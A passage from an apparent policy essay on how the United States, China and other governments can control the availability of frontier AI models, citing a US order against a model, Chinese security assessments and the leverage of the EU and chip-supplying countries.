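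The United States hosts the leading firms, so a letter from one department can change a model's availability worldwide. It would therefore gain less influence from a public model than any other government, but it lacks a settled procedure for using the power it already has. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington is going to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to set standards for doing so, because the Fable order rested on disputed facts and a bad relationship with one company.

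China can also shape its own developers' products without training a rival model. Since August 2023, companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. Beijing has much less influence over American models, beyond keeping them out of China and threatening their developers' supplies.

Governments other than those of the United States and China have to influence companies that answer first to Washington or Beijing. Contracts offer limited protection, since Anthropic obeyed the US Commerce Department even though its customers had contracts. The European Union can use the size of its market, as Italy's regulator did in effect in 2023, and the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have parts that others need. Switzerland and Singapore have less of either kind of leverage, so they have the most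 reason to prepare a fallback.
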